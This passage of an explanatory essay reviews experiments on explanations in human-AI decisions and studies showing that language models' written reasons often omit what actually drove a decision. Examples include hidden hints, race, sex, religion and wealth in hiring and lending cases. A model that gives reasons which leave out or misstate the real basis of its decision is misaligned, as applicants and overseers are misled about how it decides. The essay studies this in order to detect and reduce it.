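Neither explanation made people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time with no explanation, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article by Gallaga, reports that participants who saw gendered words overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. But they overruled correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, and they rejected significantly more correct recommendations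 than people who saw no explanation did.

The gap can narrow this way even if people cannot tell who is a professor. For example, deciding each biography by a coin toss would, on average, remove the gap.

People who thought the AI was fairer also overruled it less often. Those who gave it the lowest fairness ratings overruled 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overruled 31%. The ratings did not predict whether people were right to overrule it.

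### Sex, universities and small loans

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people respond differently when a model uses a proxy instead of the protected attribute. Their 350 participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers assigned each applicant a sex so that women repaid less often than men. Some participants saw the applicant's sex, while others saw a university, which could be a women's college.

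Each participant judged ten applicants with the AI's advice. The AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay, so its approval rate for women was 0.67 times its rate for men. A ratio of 1 would be demographic parity. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each input counted for or against the applicant.

All participants then learned that the AI had approved too few women by a common legal rule of thumb, which requires women's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times men's. Some of those who saw universities also learned which universities had mostly women students, while the others got only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table gives the changes in the ratio of women's to men's approval rates, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones.

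| Comparison | Applicant's sex shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chart, compared with no chart | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Learning of the bias, without a chart | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Learning of the bias and the link to universities, without a chart | Not applicable | +0.06 |
| Learning of the bias, with a chart | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Learning of the bias and the link, with a chart | Not applicable | +0.16* |
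| Chart and all disclosures, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

Both versions of the chart made decisions less equal. People whose chart included the applicant's sex noticed the problem and rated the AI's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale, but they still approved fewer women than people without a chart did. People whose chart included the university also approved fewer women, and they didn't notice any unfairness.

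Participants' comments suggest how this happened. They relied on their own ideas of which colleges were good when they had no charts, but some adopted the AI's view when they did. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment on bids for rental housing, in which explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair even after they stopped seeing its advice.

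Disclosing the bias and the link to universities only reversed the damage from the charts. As the last row shows, people who had both the chart and the disclosures were about as fair as people who had neither. The disclosures did make people better at recognising that the AI was unfair.

It is hard to tell from this experiment whether participants corrected the right cases. The charts raised accuracy by about four percentage points when they included sex and about two when they included the university. Disclosing the link to universities then lowered accuracy by about two points. But the researchers had built the connection between sex and repayment into the data, so following the AI's bias was bound to improve participants' accuracy. The charts that included sex also raised the share of reliable borrowers whom participants expected to pay late by seven percentage points.

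### Parole decisions with a fairness chart

The explanations in both experiments were about the inputs to a decision, and people had to work out for themselves whether the AI was fair. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead gave people a chart showing how biased the AI was, which ethnic group this harmed, and how much each input contributed.

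The 48 participants were Americans, with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. They decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the Florida records used in the debate about COMPAS. The researchers copied each criminal history across both sexes and both races, so that neither sex nor race helped predict reoffending. Every participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with advice and a chart, in varying order.

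The researchers simulated the AI, making its advice right exactly half the time and generating the charts from random numbers. For each participant, they calculated how much accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between women and men, regardless of which group had the higher accuracy.

| Percentage points or per cent | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between races | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
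| Accuracy gap between sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| Agreement with the AI | Not applicable | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Accuracy gap to expect by chance from an unbiased person | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The claim in the study's title is based on a statistically significant fall in gaps like those in the top two rows. The bottom row, which is not from the study, casts serious doubt on that claim. It is calculated from the binomial distribution for someone who is right 60% of the time, regardless of race. A participant who decided alone judged only four people of each race, so a single lucky guess changed their accuracy for that race by 25 percentage points. Participants in the later condition judged 16 people of each race, so luck mattered much less. An unbiased person's gap would therefore have roughly halved just because they made more decisions.

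Daish and colleagues were aware of this risk. They report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, but they give no figures. Although the charts dealt only with ethnic bias, the gap between the sexes fell about as much as the gap between the races, which is what one would expect if the number of decisions was responsible.

Forty-eight people is a small sample, but comparing each person with themselves gives more precise estimates than comparing separate groups would. The main problem is the inflated gaps, which could be fixed by giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition. A larger sample would only measure the same inflated gaps more precisely.

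The other results give little sign that the charts changed how people used the advice. Participants' confidence was almost the same in all three conditions. They agreed with the AI slightly less often when they had a chart, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and their overall accuracy didn't change.

Accuracy did improve on one measure, the average share of parole denials that were correct. It rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 53% with AI and 63% with the charts. The 45% is puzzling. Half the candidates reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. An average over participants could be lower if, for example, anyone who denied nobody parole was counted as zero. Participants would deny nobody more often when making 8 decisions than when making 32, so this improvement may also be partly an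 artefact.

### Did people correct the right cases?

Information about gender made the AI seem less fair in both the job and loan experiments, but it affected people's decisions in opposite ways. In the job experiment, participants who saw gendered words decided against the stereotype, while in the loan experiment, those who saw the applicant's sex in a chart approved fewer women.

One possible reason is that the gendered words were the only grounds shown for a recommendation. In the loan charts, sex appeared next to the size of the loan, the applicant's job and other ordinary factors, so people could disapprove of the bias and still find reasons to agree with the prediction. One participant defended a negative prediction about a woman by pointing to "the large amount of negatives aside from gender". It is also easier to judge for oneself whether a biography describes a professor than whether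 a stranger will repay a loan. Neither experiment tested these possibilities.

None of the three experiments gives good evidence that explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes. The explanations clearly didn't help in the job experiment. The loan experiment had no independent standard for a correct decision. The charts in the parole experiment couldn't have helped, because a warning of high bias appeared equally often with right and wrong advice.

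Fairer statistics may still be worth having. If an employer's software hides academic vacancies from too many women, halving the gap between women and men spreads the harm more evenly, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. But the people who are now misjudged instead, such as the male professors whom participants took for teachers, have no reason to see this as a correction.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling decision-makers directly how a system treats different groups. When Goyal and colleagues gave participants a figure of this kind without a chart, it had no significant effect on their decisions. A loan officer who learns that the bank's model approves too few people from group B districts is in the same position. The figure is a good reason to change the model, but it doesn't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

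## Can a language model's own account of its decision be believed?

In the cases so far, one program made the decision, and a person or a separate method explained it. A bank can also ask a language model to do both, by deciding on a loan application and writing the letter to the applicant. The letter may refer to details of her finances and read like a careful loan officer's justification. People tend to find such accounts convincing, but *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that it is unclear whether they describe the model's behaviour accurately. A language model learns to produce likely and well-received text, and ordinary training doesn't check the model's stated reasons against the calculation behind its decision.

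Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can affect the decision because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. The text may still leave out other factors that affected the decision.

### Testing the stated reasons

Suppose the model refuses the applicant and gives her debt as the reason. The bank could resubmit her application with her district changed to one from group A. If the model now approves it, and neither letter mentions the district, the letters may have left out something that affected the decision. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so researchers test many cases to rule out chance.

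In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often chose that letter for the new questions too, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the pattern.

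Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example closer to real decisions. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 responses, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age, but never sex.

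To measure this more generally, they break each question into pieces of information, such as the candidates' ages. For each piece $C_m$ in question $x$, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers, $\mathrm{CE}(x,C_m)$, and how often the explanations cite it as a reason, $\mathrm{EE}(x,C_m)$. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the pieces:

$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\mathrm{corr}_m\bigl(\mathrm{CE}(x,C_m),\,\mathrm{EE}(x,C_m)\bigr)$$

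On questions designed to elicit stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. Each test used only 30 questions, so the ranking is uncertain.

A higher score also doesn't mean that the omissions are less harmful. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of stereotypes, while GPT-4o's more often left out the reason for its caution. One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o frequently chose one of them on the same evidence. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the caution. This caution probably made the answers fairer, but the explanation was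 incomplete because it left out the role of wealth.

### Do reasoning models mention what influenced them?

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write long chains of thought. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic gave models exam questions with hints about the answers and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign that a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer.

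*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. The figures depend on how researchers judge acknowledgment, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress this information in their answers, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a bank's staff might find the real reason for a loan decision in the chain of thought, while the letter to the applicant doesn't mention it.

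### Hiring and lending decisions

A model might treat a person's race or sex differently from an artificial hint in an exam question. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns. Every prompt told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, Black and white candidates with the same résumé had almost equal chances of an interview.

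The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name, the location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash now chose to interview Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates. The gap disappeared when the models had to write brief reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Across all settings, gaps reached up to 12 points and always favoured Black candidates or women. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

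Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or sex, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's longer chains of thought for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. Some of those changes may have been random, but chance alone would not have favoured the same groups so consistently.

In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. Both explanations mentioned a military and government background and an unpolished format. The explanation for Williams described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview despite the format, while the one for Baker gave the background and format as reasons he might not be a top candidate. Someone who read only the rejection would find nothing obviously wrong with it.

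Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, partly replicated these results with the same résumés and seven models. They found hidden preferences of about 3 to 5 points, again for women and candidates with Black-sounding names. In their test with invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher when one added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion rather than a majority one. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it called the ratio an insurmountable concern when it refused one, and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when it approved the other.

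One method can find biases that a language model doesn't mention, without starting from a list of suspected ones. A language model reads some applications and proposes factors that might matter, and another program then creates pairs of applications that differ in only one factor. The method found that two models preferred loan applications written in formal language, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, but didn't cite this as a reason. A bank might not have thought to check for this, although writing style could be a proxy for education or national origin.

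The study is not evidence that models conceal most of what influences them. The models cited many factors that affected their decisions. Before testing whether factors affect decisions, the method also discards those that a model often cites, so it can't measure what share of influences go unmentioned. It counts a factor as cited even if the model dismisses it. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote in some loan cases that demographic details were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which would be misleading if the details had affected the decision.

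### Which groups do the models favour?

The direction of the bias varies with the model and the question. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to answer yes or no to matched job applications. The oldest, GPT-3.5 from 2023, favoured white and male names by about 2 points each. Later models had no significant gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points and female names by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. But the prompts gave only basic details of each job, and Karvonen and Marks had found that bias could appear when a prompt included more context.

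In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models given further training to follow human norms and preferences selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Ten comparisons of models before and after this training showed that it increased all three effects.

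Men did better when the models estimated pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models matched male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which explained part of the gap. Names, titles and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap where their effect was statistically detectable. An employer that checked only interview decisions could therefore miss a bias against women in pay.

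### When are written reasons informative?

The strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation of one decision should help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real data on subjects such as health and income. Other language models then predicted the second decision in each pair, with and without an explanation of the first. The measure is

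$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than explanations of the same decision by models from other companies, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider couldn't guess.

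Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all the predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations helped least with such dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predictions of diabetes.

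When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's race or sex was no more likely than other changes to make an explanation misleading. Differences between the tasks may explain why the hiring studies seem to conflict with this result. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, the prompts warned models against using race or sex, while the income task asked for a prediction from census data. An average measure can also miss a small bias. If a bank's model changes its decision for 4 applicants in 100 because of their religion, an explanation that mentions only income and debt may still predict most of the other decisions correctly.

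Critics also dispute how much an omission proves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any readable account must leave out some of what happens inside a model, so an account that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They studied mostly small models, and many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. For example, replacing the reasoning with three dots sometimes changed the answer, which showed that the model had relied on the reasoning.

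They also sampled many chains of thought for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it rose to about 90% in one model, but rose much less in the other two. Extra samples hardly helped with other kinds of hint. An applicant who receives a single letter gains little from knowing that another attempt might have produced a fuller one.

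But their argument does clarify what went wrong in the Baker case. The model may have rejected him because of the concerns it listed, but his name could first have led it to judge the same résumé more harshly. The reasoning would then describe a real step in the decision but leave out the discrimination.

How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the task. In an early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. Models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning is more informative when a model needs to write out its steps to solve a hard problem. When screening résumés, however, a model can easily find a plausible reason for either answer. Judging a borderline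 loan application is probably more like screening résumés than solving a hard problem.

Studies disagree about whether larger models explain themselves better. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name changes to a text that would change their own predictions, and found that success rose by 12 points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size in some model families but no clear trend among the leading commercial models. These tests measure different abilities, so a bank can't assume that a newer or larger model will write more accurate letters.

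Barez and colleagues recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but checking them before treating them as explanations. They estimate that 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 papers about chains of thought treated the text as an account of how a model worked. A bank could check by changing the religion, sex or district in many applications and comparing the decisions, regardless of the stated reasons.

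### Removing race and sex from the calculation

Karvonen and Marks used interpretability research to reduce the bias itself. As a language model processes text, each layer produces *activations*, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these lists, and that moving the activations along that direction makes the concept more or less present. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions for race and sex.

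For race, they ran the model on invented decision scenarios about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group, $r_+$ and $r_-$, at every layer. They took the difference between the averages, divided each number by its usual spread, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $u$. They then calculated the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along this direction and changed every later activation $v$ as follows:

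$$b=\tfrac12\bigl(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\bigr),\qquad v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)\,u$$

The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction. Suppose it averages 10 for one group and 4 for the other. The formula then sets it to the midpoint, 7, for every candidate and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer and for every word or part of a word that the model processed.

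They edited four models with public parameters. In realistic hiring scenarios, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of a candidate's race was their college. Before the edit, the models favoured alumni of two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. Deleting names from the résumés would not have prevented this, because the college still indicated race.

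The table shows what happened to the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and to the share of candidates they accepted in a realistic scenario.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Accepted before the edit | Accepted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

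Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but this is doubtful for the last model. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower rate would raise the average acceptance rate by only 6 points, and this model's average rose by 13.5 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient in general. A bank that edited a lending model this way would have to recheck its default rate.

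The edit may also leave some information about race in the model. *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?* (2026) explains that even the best methods of this type guarantee only that a linear formula can't recover the attribute from the activations. A more complicated calculation might still recover it. Removing more directions can remove more bias, but according to *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) it can also make a model worse at its main task. An earlier attempt by other researchers to erase racial bias from two smaller models reduced it by only about 50% and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

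Each edit covers only the attributes that someone chose. Karvonen and Marks dealt with Black and white candidates and women and men, so their edit might not help the disabled candidates in the study by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also examined the internal workings of Olmo-3-32B. On average across the layers, later training had moved the model towards hiring disabled candidates much less than towards hiring women or Black candidates. In the final layer, it had moved the model slightly against disabled candidates. Such measurements could help developers decide what to correct next.

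Here interpretability made decisions fairer without explaining any of them to the people concerned. The researchers found the bias, and confirmed that they had reduced it, by comparing interview rates for matched résumés rather than by relying on the models' reasons. They could have made the same comparison with a completely opaque model. They needed access to the models' internals only to make the change, and an employer that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have that access.

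A rejected candidate would learn nothing from the list of numbers that defines the direction for race, but the edit could still make a rejection letter more accurate. A letter that cites only a lack of experience is misleading if the candidate's race also affected the decision. If the edit removes that influence, the same letter no longer misleads the candidate by leaving out race.
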